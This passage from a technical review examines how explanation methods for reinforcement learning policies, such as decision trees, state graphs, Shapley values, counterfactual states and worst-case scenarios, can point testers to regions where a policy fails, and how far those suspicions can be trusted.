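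Their main experiment uses Navigation 2, a task in which an agent must reach a goal without hitting obstacles, walls or boundaries. They recorded 500 episodes, built the graph and picked out the highest-risk nodes. Then they ran another 500 episodes and, in some of the states in those nodes, forced the agent to take harmful actions chosen by a separate policy trained to cause violations. At an attack rate of 50%, the agent's safety score, the share of the maximum episode length during which it acted safely, fell by about 72%.

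The fall shows that bad actions in these regions do serious damage, but not that the policy would take them, because another policy chose them. To find faults in the policy, a tester would start episodes in the same high-risk nodes and let the policy choose its own actions. Comparing the attack with one at randomly chosen states would show how much of the damage came from choosing risky nodes.

In the user evaluation, 270 people saw explanations of agents under attack, with and without a safety mechanism. Each person saw the two estimates for single states, a CAPS graph, or the combined graph from xSRL. They answered questions about what the agent would do, why, and whether it would reach the goal safely.

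| Explanation | Correct answers, unsafe agents | Correct answers, safe agents |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates for single states | 48.1% | 68.9% |
| CAPS graph | 60.4% | 73.7% |
| xSRL graph | 60.4% | 77.4% |

The graph helped people understand the unsafe agents, but adding the risk values to it didn't help them further. When participants were finally asked which of two agents was safer, 84% chose correctly with CAPS, 81% with xSRL and 70% with the single-state estimates, averaged over the three safety mechanisms. They had already watched videos of an agent failing and succeeding under attack, so this task was easier than finding an unknown fault. The graphs also described the policy only roughly, since the action they predicted matched the agent's real one at most 63% of the time.

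### Trees that classify states by risk

In *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) fit decision trees to the risk in the task itself. They wanted to explain a shield, a program that watches an agent and blocks actions that are too risky. A shield is usually a huge table that lists the allowed actions for every state, so people can't easily see why it blocked an action.

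The method needs a model of the environment that gives the probability of every transition. From this model, Rieder and colleagues compute the risk of each action, meaning the probability that a safety violation follows within a set number of steps (or ever) if the agent takes the action and then behaves as safely as possible. They compare the risk with a threshold ε and sort the states into four classes:

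- In a **safe** state, every action has a risk of at most ε.
- In a **critical** state, some actions are within the threshold and others exceed it.
- In a **dangerous** state, every action exceeds the threshold, although no violation has happened yet.
- In an **unsafe** state, a violation has already happened.

A first decision tree assigns every state to its class without error. For a critical or dangerous state, an operator can consult a second tree, which covers only the states in the same leaf of the first tree and shows which actions the shield allows there. A third tree gives example runs that end in a violation after the agent takes a blocked action. In a version of Frozen Lake, where an agent crosses slippery ice between holes, the third tree showed why the shield blocked the agent from going north from one square. The example runs that led from there into a hole had a combined probability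 of 0.08, just over the threshold of 0.075.

Splitting up the explanation keeps the trees small. For a three-lane highway on which the agent can change speed, the shield's table had 232,216 entries, and a single tree for it had 555 nodes. When the explanation was split, the first-level tree had 57 nodes and the second-level trees averaged about 45. Rieder and colleagues measure how understandable a tree is by its size and have not run a user study. People also supplied some of the variables, such as the distance that would remain to the next car if the agent braked. These variables let the trees describe slanted boundaries that ordinary boxes can't represent well.

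The risk in these trees assumes the safest possible behaviour after the first action, so the trees don't describe what a trained policy does, but they can help separate avoidable failures from unavoidable ones. A failure from a dangerous state is little evidence about the policy, since even the safest policy would exceed the risk threshold there. From a critical state, at least one action keeps the risk within the threshold. A tester could therefore start the unshielded policy in each critical leaf and count how often it takes a forbidden action or fails. Rieder and colleagues didn't use their leaves this way.

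### Comparing the three forms

The choice between trees, rules and graphs depends first on what information the tester has.

| Form | What it needs | The regions it gives |
|---|---|---|
| Tree fitted to actions | Recorded states and actions | Boxes that cover every state, visited or not |
| Tree fitted to outcomes | Recorded episodes, including enough failures | Boxes where failures were frequent |
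| Rules mined by LEGIBLE | Recorded states and actions, Q-values, relations written by a person | Partial boxes that may overlap and leave gaps |
| Graph from CAPS or xSRL | Recorded transitions, value estimates and statements from a user; safety costs for xSRL | Clusters of recorded states |
| Risk tree for a shield | A model with all transition probabilities | Sets of states in the same risk class |

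Keeping explanations short can hide rare failures. LEGIBLE drops any rule that applies in less than 1% of recorded cases, and CAPS penalises graphs with many nodes. Both choices make sense for describing ordinary behaviour, but they may drop a small region where the policy fails or merge it into a large safe one.

Trees have a different weakness, which is that their boxes extend into places where the tester has no data. If the cart never went beyond 1.9 units in the recorded episodes, a leaf with the condition "above 1.5" still covers every position out to the end of the track, so the action it gives for a cart at 2.2 units is only a guess.

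When a region groups dissimilar states, averaging can also hide the dangerous ones. Suppose a node in an xSRL graph has 100 states, of which 95 have a risk of 0.01 and five have a risk of 0.9. The average is about 0.05, so the node looks safe. A leaf of an action tree has the same problem because it shows only the most common action. If the policy pushes right in most of the leaf's states and left in a few, the leaf shows only the push to the right.

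In a graph, merging can also create paths that no episode follows. Suppose nodes A and B lead to node M equally often. Episodes that arrive from A always recover, and those from B always run off the track. The graph shows that half the transitions from M end in failure, so a tester who follows the arrows would give A and B the same 50% risk, when the true risks are 0% for A and 100% for B.

Merging states can also hide a real path. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a small task in which a learning algorithm merges states with nearly equal Q-values. The algorithm tries every action often enough to meet its own exploration requirement, but it never leaves the first two states, and its model gives the merged state zero probability of reaching the goal. If the goal were a crash instead, a graph built from this model would show no path to it.

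Groups of states can be too large or too small to predict faults well. Zolfagharian and colleagues trained a classifier to predict CartPole faults from such groups, which they call abstract states. With 1,035 abstract states, it was 97% accurate. With only four, accuracy fell to 77% because the groups mixed states that led to different outcomes. With 195,073, it fell to 63%, no better than calling every episode fault-free, presumably because most groups were too small to recur across episodes.

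A tester can check a suspicious region for such mixing after running the test episodes. In the invented CartPole box, the tester could compare the failure rates for starts between 1.5 and 1.85 units and starts between 1.85 and 2.2. If the rates are 5% and 90%, the box contains two situations, and the tester should split it before deciding what to retrain.

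## Feature attributions, counterfactual states and worst-case scenarios

Unlike a tree or a graph, an explanation of a single decision, such as why a car braked at one moment, doesn't give the tester a ready-made region of states.

### Shapley values and a braking controller

A Shapley value is a share of the credit for a result. Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953 to divide a payoff among players who had worked together. To explain a policy's decision, researchers treat the state variables as the players and the policy's score for an action as the payoff.

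Suppose a car controller has two inputs, the distance d to an obstacle ahead and the speed v. When the car is 40 metres from the obstacle and moving at 20 metres per second, the controller's score for braking is 0.8. The tester works out what the score would be if fewer inputs were known.

| Known inputs | Braking score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.2 |
| d only | 0.3 |
| v only | 0.7 |
| Both | 0.8 |

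If d comes first, it raises the score from 0.2 to 0.3, and v then raises it to 0.8. If v comes first, it raises the score from 0.2 to 0.7, and d adds the last 0.1. The Shapley value of an input is its average contribution over all possible orders, so v receives 0.5 and d receives 0.1. For n inputs, the formula is

φᵢ = Σ [|C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n!] × [f(C ∪ {i}) − f(C)], summed over every set C of inputs that leaves out i

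where f(C) is the score when only the inputs in C are known. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in C come before i. The values always add up to the full score minus the score with no inputs, here 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6.

The controller brakes almost entirely because of the car's speed. If distance matters as little in other states, the controller may fail to brake when the car is slow and very close to the obstacle, so this is the region to test. The Shapley values don't define "slow" or "very close", so the tester has to choose the limits. With full braking of 6 m/s², a car moving at 4 m/s stops in about 1.3 metres. The tester could start episodes at 1 to 4 m/s and 2 to 5 metres from a stationary obstacle, where the car still has room to stop.

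Shapley values apply only to the state for which the tester computed them, so extending them to other states is a guess. Distance may have little effect on a controller's action at 40 metres but a large effect at 3 metres. Before running any episodes, the tester can check the guess with little effort by computing the controller's action in a few states from the region.

A feature with a low Shapley value can also have a strong effect. Suppose the four scores were 0.2, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.3, in the same order as in the table. Distance would add 0.4 when it came first and subtract 0.4 when it came second, so its Shapley value would be zero.

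The controller can't run without a distance, so an "unknown" distance has to be replaced with possible values. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) describes two common ways to do this. One averages the score over the distances in all recorded states, which can combine speeds and distances that never occur together. The other averages only over distances that occur with the known speed, which keeps the combinations realistic but can give credit to an input that the controller ignores. If cars near obstacles were usually slow in the recordings, knowing the distance would help predict the speed, and d would receive credit even if the controller used only v.

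Two inputs have four subsets, but 38 inputs have about 275 billion. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that researchers have to approximate both the scores f(C) and the sum in tasks with many variables.

Even exact Shapley values don't measure danger. In an earlier paper, *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2023), Beechey, Smith and Şimşek showed that Shapley values applied to a policy explain its decisions but not its performance, so the tester can't tell from the 0.1 for distance whether the controller will crash. A method by Davoodi and Komeili (2021), which Saulières describes, is closer to what the tester needs because it estimates how much each variable contributes to reaching risky states.

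### IxDRL: explaining moments of low confidence

A tester can't study the attributions for every step of every episode. Sequeira and Gervasio (2023), in *IXDRL*, present a toolkit that picks out unusual moments and explains only those. One of its seven measures is the agent's confidence in its choice of action:

confidence = 1 − 2J, where J = −(1 / log n) Σ p(a) log p(a)

Here p(a) is the probability of action a, n is the number of actions, and J is the entropy scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Confidence is 1 if the policy puts all its probability on one action and −1 if every action is equally likely. If a policy chooses between two actions with probabilities of 90% and 10%, its confidence is only about 0.06. Huang and colleagues use low entropy to find critical states, whereas Sequeira and Gervasio treat high entropy as a sign that the agent may need more training.

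The analysis has four steps:

1. Run the policy for 1,000 episodes and record the measures at every step.
2. Flag the steps where a measure is abnormal, meaning far outside the middle half of its recorded values.
3. Fit a second model that predicts the measure from readable features of the state, such as the size and health of each army.
4. Compute SHAP values, a form of Shapley value for predictive models, to find which features account for the abnormal value.

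Their main example comes from the strategy game StarCraft II, where the agent commands an army that has to destroy an enemy building. The agent succeeded in 36% of episodes, lost all its units in 25% and ran out of time in the rest. During an episode it can win Banshees, which are attack aircraft that the building's defenders can't shoot down, and it usually commands them with high confidence.

In one episode, its confidence in using the Banshees dropped suddenly around step 85. The replay showed that the Banshees had stopped attacking the building and turned away, while the ground units had begun to fight enemy infantry. The SHAP values reflected the same events. Sequeira and Gervasio concluded that the aircraft had to help the ground units, which might lead to losses on the ground.

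Sequeira and Gervasio noticed similar patterns at other moments of low confidence, but left automatic grouping of these moments to future work. A person still has to watch the replays and express the pattern as a condition, such as "the agent has Banshees and its ground units are fighting infantry". They suggested retraining the agent with a different reward, but didn't start episodes in such states or count the losses.

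The SHAP values also explain the second model's prediction of confidence, not the policy. Sequeira and Gervasio left two of the measures out of this analysis because their models predicted those measures poorly.

Low confidence may not indicate a fault. The same toolkit gave an average confidence of −0.8 to an agent that controlled a hopping robot very well. The agent's confidence in moving the foot joint was lowest when the robot was in mid-air, where the joint has little effect.

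An earlier study of the StarCraft agent, *Global and Local Analysis of Interestingness for Competency-Aware Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sequeira, Hostetler and Gervasio, 2022), points to a region that is easier to define. It grouped episodes by its measures of interestingness. In three of the seven groups, the agent won siege tanks and then wandered around with low average confidence. A tester could start episodes in which the agent already has tanks, although wandering is poor play rather than a safety violation.

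### Counterfactual states and the decision boundary

Suppose that at a distance of 40 metres, the braking controller brakes at 20 m/s but not at 14 m/s. The slower state is then a counterfactual state for the faster one, and the decision boundary, where the policy's action changes, lies between them. The tester can narrow it down by trying 17 m/s, then 15.5 m/s if the controller still brakes, and so on.

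Repeating this at other distances traces the boundary. If the controller starts to brake at about 15 m/s whatever the distance, the tester has an upper limit for "slow", which the Shapley values didn't provide. At 10 m/s, the car needs about 8.3 metres to stop, so at 10 metres from the obstacle it can still stop if it brakes almost immediately, but the controller doesn't brake. The tester can therefore choose states below 15 m/s where the car has only just enough room to stop.

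Any policy that uses more than one action has decision boundaries, so being near one isn't a fault. To find a fault, the tester has to know where the boundary should be. In this example the stopping distance determines that, but in many tasks a person has to judge.

A counterfactual can also show what the policy responded to. *Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel, 2024) reproduces a traffic scene in which removing a pedestrian changes a car's decision from "Stop" to "Go". If the car had still stopped, it might have been reacting to something else, such as a red light. A tester could then place pedestrians on roads without traffic lights.

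Qian, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, find boundary states automatically. They compute Shapley values for recorded states and group the values into as many clusters as there are actions. They find a point midway between each pair of cluster centres, map it back to a state and check which action the policy takes there. The nine actions in Ms. Pac-Man gave 36 boundary points. However, the 16 state variables in this experiment come from a neural network that compresses the screen image, so a condition such as "feature 12 is at most 14,173" has no obvious meaning. A tester would find it hard to set up a matching starting state. The method also doesn't determine which boundary states are dangerous.

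### RACCER: counterfactual states that the agent can reach

Most methods for finding counterfactual states look for the smallest change in the state's variables that changes the action. In *RACCER*, Gajcin and Dusparic (2024) argue that this is the wrong way to measure closeness in reinforcement learning, because two states can have similar variables and still be many actions apart. In one of their tasks, an agent has to shoot a dragon, but a tree may block its line of fire. Removing the tree changes only one variable, but the agent would have to walk to the tree and chop it down, and other trees may grow in the meantime. Some small changes are impossible whatever the agent does. If a tester made such a change and the policy failed in the resulting state, that failure might never happen in use.

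RACCER therefore searches through sequences of actions that start from the original state. It looks for a sequence with a low value of

L = αR + βF + γS

where R is the number of actions, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and F is 1 minus the probability that the policy would choose those actions. To obtain S, the method simulates the sequence several times and subtracts from 1 the share of runs that end with the policy choosing the target action. The weights α, β and γ set the importance of each term. (Gajcin and Dusparic call F "fidelity", but here the word refers to how likely the path is.) RACCER keeps only end states in which the policy chooses the target action and returns the one with the lowest L.

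Gajcin and Dusparic compared RACCER with GANterfactual-RL, which uses a generative network to turn a state into one where the policy should choose another action. In the dragon task, the policy chose the target action in only 58% of the network's states, and 24% of the network's states broke the rules of the game. A search of up to 20 actions ahead found almost none of the network's states. RACCER's states were all possible, and the policy chose the target action in every one, as the method requires.

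RACCER found no counterfactual in 123 cases, about a quarter of the total. In 80 of those 123, a well-trained agent would never have chosen the target action. A failed search can be useful to a tester. If a car is approaching an obstacle and the search finds no reachable state in which the controller brakes, that is a good reason to start test episodes from the car's current state.

Preferring likely paths is less useful for finding rare faults, because it leads to states that ordinary episodes already visit. A tester could lower β to give unlikely paths a better chance. Frost and colleagues (2021) went further. According to *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning* (2025), they guided agents to varied, unseen states and showed people how the agents behaved from there.

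In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems*, Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic (2026) tried newer versions of RACCER on a simulated bike-sharing system with 38 state variables. All the states from the RACCER versions were plausible, compared with 82% of those from GANterfactual-RL. The original RACCER took about 191 seconds per explanation and the fastest new version took about 35. GANterfactual-RL took less than a millisecond, but first needed many hours of training.

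One new version, RACCER-Rewind, goes back several steps and looks for earlier actions that would have led to a different decision. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) also generates earlier states, using a model that predicts backwards in time. The tester still has to judge which decision was wrong and how far the region around it extends. None of the three papers on counterfactual search counted failures in test episodes started from the states it found.

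### Worst-case scenarios from a hostile environment

A tester can also ask how badly things could go from a given state if every chance outcome went against the policy. Saulières, Cooper and Bannay (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Explained via Reinforcement Learning*, show this with a short sequence of states and actions called a worst-case scenario. They also produce a best-case and a most probable scenario.

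Saulières and colleagues first prove that finding the exact worst case is W[1]-hard when the parameter is the scenario's length k, so researchers don't expect any algorithm to solve it efficiently in general, even for small k. The proof uses a known hard problem, finding k + 1 points in a network that are all directly linked to one another. They build a task in which chance determines how an agent moves around the network, and the worst possible result occurs exactly when the agent has visited such a group.

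Trying every sequence quickly becomes impractical. With three possible outcomes per step, there are 243 sequences of five steps but almost 3.5 billion of 20 steps. The hardness result applies to tasks with very many states, but on a small grid, a program can compute the exact worst case by working backwards from the last step.

For larger tasks, Saulières and colleagues train a second policy to play the environment:

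1. Freeze the agent's policy.
2. At each step, give the second policy the state and the agent's action, and let it choose the outcome from those that chance could produce.
3. Reward it when the agent does badly. In Frozen Lake, it gains 1 if the agent falls into a hole and loses 1 if the agent reaches the goal.
4. After training, let the two policies play against each other from the chosen state for k steps.

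Each worst-case scenario was scored by comparing it with 10,000 random ones from the same state. A score of 1 means none of the random scenarios was worse. On a 4×4 Frozen Lake map, the scenarios for all seven states tested scored 1. On an 8×8 map, the average over 20 states was 0.83. The low scores were in a part of the map the agent had seldom explored during training.

In a second task, four drones had to spread out over a windy grid without hitting trees or each other. Their policy averaged 11.69 out of 12 near the end of training, but from one starting position the hostile wind made two drones crash within six steps. Such a scenario can be extremely unlikely. The wind blows left with probability 0.1, so six gusts to the left in a row would hit a given drone about once in a million attempts. To measure how often the policy fails, the tester has to run it with random wind.

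Saulières and colleagues already ran 10,000 random scenarios from a chosen state, using the trained policy and ordinary chance, which is close to steps 3 and 4 of the testing procedure. They used these runs to score the explanation but didn't report how often the policy failed.

On a 7×7 Frozen Lake map with a safe route, the hostile policy learned nothing because the agent was never in a position where it could be pushed into a hole. Saulières and colleagues consider this strong evidence that the agent's policy is good, and on a map this small, an exact calculation could confirm that. In a larger task, a hostile policy might also learn nothing because it rarely encountered failures during training. Saulières and colleagues warn that a hostile policy may provide no useful information about states it never visited, and these may be the states that ordinary tests miss.

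The method also needs random transitions. CartPole has none, so the best and worst cases from any state are the same.

To get a region from a worst-case scenario, the tester has to go back along the scenario's path to the last state where a different action could have kept the agent safe. In the drone task, this might be the last moment when a drone could have moved away from a tree. The tester would then vary the drones' positions around those in that state and start the test episodes from the varied positions.

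## How far an explanation can be trusted to point at a fault

A tester who starts episodes in a region because an explanation made it look unsafe relies on three premises:

1. The explanation matches what the policy does there.
2. What looks wrong in the explanation is wrong.
3. The fault lies in states that matter, meaning that the policy can reach them and that the fault leads to an avoidable violation.

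A suspicion depends on all three premises, and each can fail separately. If each premise holds 80% of the time when the earlier ones hold, only about half of all suspicions are correct (0.8³ ≈ 0.51).

### Fidelity, and where the errors lie

For a surrogate model, the usual measure of fidelity is a simple share:

fidelity = recorded states where surrogate and policy choose the same action / all recorded states

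Suppose a tester records 10,000 states from ordinary CartPole episodes. The cart is within 1.5 units of the centre in 9,800 of them and further out in the other 200, where it may run out of track. A decision tree chooses the same action as the policy in all 9,800 central states and a different one in all 200 outer states. Its fidelity is 98% overall but zero in the outer states.

CartPole has only two actions, so in those 200 states the tree shows the opposite of the policy's push. The tree therefore shows a nonexistent fault wherever the policy pushes correctly, and where the policy pushes the wrong way, it shows a correct push, which gives the tester no reason to start an episode there.

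A learning algorithm could easily produce such a tree. It is designed to minimize total errors, and errors in the outer states can add at most two percentage points to the error rate. If the tree may have only a few branches, another branch in the middle of the track often reduces errors more than a branch for the outer states.

The tester can catch this problem before running any episodes by drawing 300 states from the suspicious region and comparing the tree's action with the policy's in each. If the actions match in all 300, the rate of disagreement in the region is probably below 1%, because a rate of 1% would produce at least one disagreement about 95% of the time.

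Evenly spread errors also matter if the tester runs the tree in place of the policy to save time. A tree that agrees with the policy on 98% of steps would choose a different action about ten times in a 500-step episode, and each different action could lead to states that the policy would never have visited. The test episodes therefore have to run the policy itself.

This measure doesn't work for explanations that don't choose actions, such as saliency maps, which are heat maps showing which parts of an image most affect a network's output. *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (Olson, Khanna and colleagues, 2021) cites a 2018 finding by Adebayo and colleagues that some saliency methods gave the same maps after the network's weights were randomised. Maps that stay the same when the weights are randomised can't be describing what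 the network learned.

*Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Gyevnar and Towers, 2025) criticizes researchers for overwhelmingly evaluating explanations by fidelity and performance and neglecting tests with people. Researchers who do involve people tend to ask them how clear or satisfying an explanation was. The paper recommends objective tasks instead, such as predicting the agent's next action or its goal. But someone who can predict all of a policy's actions may still fail to notice that one of them is dangerous.

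### Saliency claims under experiment

The second premise depends on the person who reads the explanation. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) examined how researchers interpret saliency maps of game-playing agents. A search of 90 papers found 46 claims about agents' behaviour in 11 of them. Forty of the claims were proposed explanations of what the agent had learned. Only three came with further experiments, and one of those experiments just produced more saliency maps from other runs. Some claims were too vague for any experiment to refute, such as the claim that an agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy.

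Atrey and colleagues suggest stating such claims in a fixed form: certain objects are salient, so the agent has learned a certain representation, which results in a certain behaviour. An experimenter can then change the objects and see whether the prediction holds. They did this in ToyBox, a version of several Atari games that lets the experimenter set every object's position. Changing the game state avoids a problem with saliency methods, which often blur or mask part of the picture and so give the network an image that the game could never produce. They tested three claims with three kinds of saliency map.

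In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. A popular claim is that agents learn to aim at a tunnel through the wall, and the tunnel was salient. Atrey and colleagues shifted the bricks sideways, expecting the saliency to move with the tunnel. The saliency weakened when the bricks moved left and strengthened when they moved right. Moving the ball and paddle as well didn't restore the original pattern.

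In Amidar, a game that resembles Pac-Man, the displayed score was often as salient as the player's figure, so the agent might have been using the score to guide its route. Atrey and colleagues froze the score, made it count down from 3,000, reset it to zero at intervals or replaced it with random numbers, and averaged 50 runs for each change. The agent earned less, usually because it died early, and the size of the drop depended on the change. The score's saliency hardly differed from its saliency in normal games.

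In the game Amidar, enemies close to the player seemed more salient, which suggested that the agent had learned to attend to them. But across 1,000 frames, the correlations between distance and saliency were weak, and they were positive for some enemies and negative for others. Saliency also barely changed when Atrey and colleagues moved the enemies closer or further away, so the apparent pattern was not real.

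"Exploratory Not Explanatory" concludes that saliency maps are a tool for exploration and can't establish an explanation without other evidence. Its Breakout experiment moved the tunnel in the brick wall and measured where the saliency went, not where the agent sent the ball, so it is less conclusive about the agent than about the map. An agent could aim at every tunnel while the map highlighted only some of them. Counting how often the ball entered the moved tunnel would have been a more direct test of whether the agent aims at tunnels.

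A suspicion about safety can take a similar form, with a region, an action and an outcome. For example, we might suspect that when the cart is more than 1.5 units to the right and still moving right, the policy pushes too late, so the cart runs off the track in more than a fifth of episodes. Test episodes can show that any part of this is false.

### Real faults in states that don't matter

The Amidar agent's dependence on the displayed score is a real defect, and the saliency map gave the first hint of it. But the score display always works normally in an ordinary game, so the agent never reaches the altered states in which it dies early. The third premise therefore fails unless the agent might play with a different display.

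The tester therefore has to decide which starting states are realistic before treating a failure as a fault worth repairing. The third premise also fails for unavoidable violations and for harmless losses of reward, such as the wasted steps that LEGIBLE found in Pac-Man.

### Finding a planted fault with counterfactual states

Researchers can measure how well explanations help people find faults by planting a fault in an agent and asking people to identify it. Olson and colleagues trained a Space Invaders agent with part of the screen masked so that it couldn't see its own ship. After 160 million game steps, its average score was almost equal to a normal agent's.

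Sixty people who weren't experts in machine learning took part, 30 in each of two groups. They first watched each agent play one game, then said which agent was malfunctioning and whether it was blind to the aliens, the bullets, the ship or the barriers. Next they studied 20 screens, ten for each agent. Each screen was shown with a counterfactual state, which is a changed version of the screen on which the agent would have acted differently. Another image highlighted the changes. The participants marked which objects they thought the agent paid attention to, saw a tally of their own answers, and answered the first questions again.

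A generative network produced the changed screens for one group. The other group saw real frames, chosen from 25 million recorded ones as the closest to the original in the agent's internal representation.

| | Generated screens | Real frames |
|---|---|---|
| Identified the flawed agent before the explanation | 57% | 63% |
| Identified the flawed agent afterwards | 90% | 47% |
| Named the flaw afterwards | 60% | 17% |

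Nobody had named the flaw beforehand, and random guessing would give 12.5% in the last row. The drop from 63% to 47% wasn't statistically significant. (One passage in the paper reports a significant gain for this group, which contradicts the paper's own counts.)

The generated screens worked because they never moved the ship for the flawed agent. The ship's position had no effect on that agent's action, so the network left it unchanged. The real frames often differed from the original in many ways at once, and some showed the ship in a new place. *GANterfactual-RL* (2023) tested a second generator and also found that neither its screens nor those made with Olson and colleagues' method move the ship when a flawed agent can't see it, though both sometimes move it for a normal agent.

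In a separate study, 30 people rated the generated screens 4.0 out of 6 for realism, compared with 4.97 for real frames. The generated screens were therefore more useful even though they looked less realistic. A tester needs a picture to be faithful to the policy in order to form a suspicion. Faithfulness to the game is a separate property, which becomes essential when the tester wants to start an episode from the picture.

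The tally alone can't account for the improvement, since the group with real frames also saw a tally and didn't improve. But the task was easier than a real search for faults, because the participants knew that one of two agents had a malfunction and chose its cause from four options. Olson and colleagues also adjusted a generator setting for the flawed agent to make the changes easy to see. A tester who didn't know which agent was flawed couldn't have done that on purpose. The study covers steps 1 and 2 of the procedure, and nobody tested whether the blindness caused losses from unusual starting positions.

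### Letting people choose what to see

*ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2024) lets the tester search recorded episodes for situations of interest. The tester picks conditions from menus, such as "starts in lane 2 and ends in lane 4". The system converts them into a formula of temporal logic, which describes the order of events, and finds clips that satisfy it.

In a debugging study, thirteen graduate students with some knowledge of AI looked for a hidden trigger in a driving agent. The agent drove normally until it was in lane 2 and above another car on the screen. Then a second policy took over and tried to hit other cars. Eight students used ASQ-IT, and five watched clips chosen by HIGHLIGHTS, which picks important moments by the gap between Q-values. After a practice task with another agent, the students saw two videos of the fault and proposed possible triggers. They then used their system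 to check their ideas and gave a final answer. An exact final answer scored 3 points and a partly correct one scored 1. An initial list of several ideas that included the exact trigger scored 2.

Four of the five HIGHLIGHTS users included the exact trigger among their first ideas, compared with two of the eight ASQ-IT users. But three HIGHLIGHTS users later rejected it for a vaguer idea. The HIGHLIGHTS average fell from 2.0 to 1.4, while the ASQ-IT average rose from 1.0 to 1.9. In the end, four of the eight ASQ-IT users and one of the five HIGHLIGHTS users gave the exact trigger.

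These groups are too small to show which system is better. If both were equally good, at least four of the five exact answers would fall in the ASQ-IT group by chance about 32% of the time. How people worked is more informative. One ASQ-IT user suspected the combination of lane 2 and a car below, searched for it, and then searched for each condition separately, which ruled out the lane as the sole cause. HIGHLIGHTS users couldn't ask for such clips. One said that even a hundred more videos wouldn't help, because the task was to refute an idea.

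Searching by condition resembles targeted initialisation, but ASQ-IT searches only recorded episodes, so it can't find a trigger the agent never met in them. Amitai and colleagues also didn't estimate how often the agent crashed after the trigger.

After-action review provides a fixed procedure for searching for faults. Armed forces use it to compare what people expected to happen in an exercise with what did happen. Dodge, Khanna and colleagues adapted it for AI in 2021 as AAR/AI. *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) describes this protocol as a series of attempts to refute ideas about an agent. An assessor who has written down a prediction can't easily reinterpret the outcome afterwards. Such reinterpretation is a weakness of the saliency claims that Atrey and colleagues collected.

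### When ordinary behaviour hides the fault

Clips from ordinary episodes can give people false confidence. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories*, Frost, Watkins and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to reach a goal in a small world of four connected rooms. During training, the agent nearly always started in the same room, and it usually failed when it started in certain other rooms. To show people more of its behaviour, the researchers interrupted an episode at a random point, used a second policy to lead the agent to an unusual but reachable state, and then returned control to the agent's own policy.

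People recruited online watched ten clips and answered ten questions. One group saw random clips from ordinary episodes, another saw clips containing critical states, and a third saw the agent continue from unusual states. In the first task, participants saw the agent in a new room and chose which of three videos showed what it did next. In the second, they predicted whether it would reach the goal.

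| Clips | Chose the right video | People | Predicted success or failure correctly | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 4.0% | 10 | 63.2% | 19 |
| Critical states | 14.6% | 10 | 64.1% | 17 |
| Unusual states | 36.4% | 10 | 69.0% | 21 |

People who saw clips of unusual states did significantly better than the others in the first task but not in the second. Even in the first task, they did only about as well as guessing, which would give 33.3%. They came out ahead because the ordinary clips and critical states misled the others. One of the wrong videos always showed an agent that reached the goal, and people who had seen the agent succeed ten times probably chose that one.

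Frost and colleagues noticed that many participants assumed an agent that does well in one situation does well everywhere. Clips and state scores taken only from successful episodes encourage this assumption, even when they describe those episodes perfectly. Developers with more time and experience might do better than these participants, who had to judge an unfamiliar agent from ten short videos.

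The clips from unusual states come close to step 3 of the procedure, since they show how the policy acts when it starts in states that ordinary episodes don't reach. Frost and colleagues used the clips to inform people but didn't calculate failure rates for particular regions from them.

### EvalXRL: judging an explanation by the repair

None of these studies went on to repair the agent. Rachum and colleagues propose a benchmark, EvalXRL, to measure repairs made by a coding agent, which is a language model that can read and edit programs, run experiments and retrain the policy. The coding agent would receive a deliberately broken agent, the source code and one explanation method, which it could use as often as its budget allows.

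The planned tasks include a small treasure hunt, data-centre cooling and traffic-light control. One fault is a discount factor of 0.3 instead of 0.99, which makes the agent undervalue distant treasure. Another is a temperature sensor that reads 5°C too high. Some agents will have no error in their code, such as a cooling policy that was trained on summer weather but has to work in winter.

The score for a repair is

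(P_repaired − P_broken) / (P_intact − P_broken), limited to the range from 0 to 1

where P is performance on the task. If the broken agent earns 20, the repaired one 80 and an intact one 100, the score is 0.75. The coding agent will also attempt each repair without an explanation method. If it then scores 0.70, the method gets credit only for the difference of 0.05. In a further condition, the coding agent will receive a plain description of the fault, which gives a rough upper limit on how much any explanation could help.

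The EvalXRL paper presents a design and three hypotheses but no results yet, and leaves the pilot to a later publication. One hypothesis is that for at least one combination of method and fault, the explanation will lead to a significantly worse repair than no explanation. Rachum and colleagues expect this when a method identifies a real symptom that isn't the cause.

They base their caution partly on three studies of language models. By their account, ALMANACS (2023) tested whether explanations help a language model predict behaviour, and no explanation method did better than giving no explanation. AuditBench (2026) found that tools which do well in isolation often fail to help an agent investigating a model. In Pando (2026), most methods that use a model's internals did no better than querying it from outside on the same budget.

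These results transfer only loosely to trained policies, because looking for a language model's hidden tendency is different from looking for states where a controller crashes. They are still a good reason to include a baseline without explanations. Tests of reinforcement learning policies can produce similarly surprising results. In some driving tasks, for example, random rules did better than LEGIBLE's mined rules.

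EvalXRL would measure rare failures poorly even if it worked as planned. If a fault makes an agent crash once in 110,000 episodes, the broken and intact agents have almost the same average performance. The denominator of the score is therefore close to zero, and small random differences could make the score jump from 0 to 1. Comparing explanations as guides to rare failures would require a different measure, such as the failure rate from chosen starting states.

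### The cost of being wrong

One can still defend explanations despite these weaknesses by arguing that a false suspicion wastes only test time. Suppose an explanation yields 20 suspicious regions, and the tester runs 300 episodes in each. If 18 regions are safe, the tester has wasted 5,400 episodes. Those episodes take very little computing in CartPole. In a driving simulator that needs a minute per episode, they take 90 hours, which may still be worthwhile to find two real faults.

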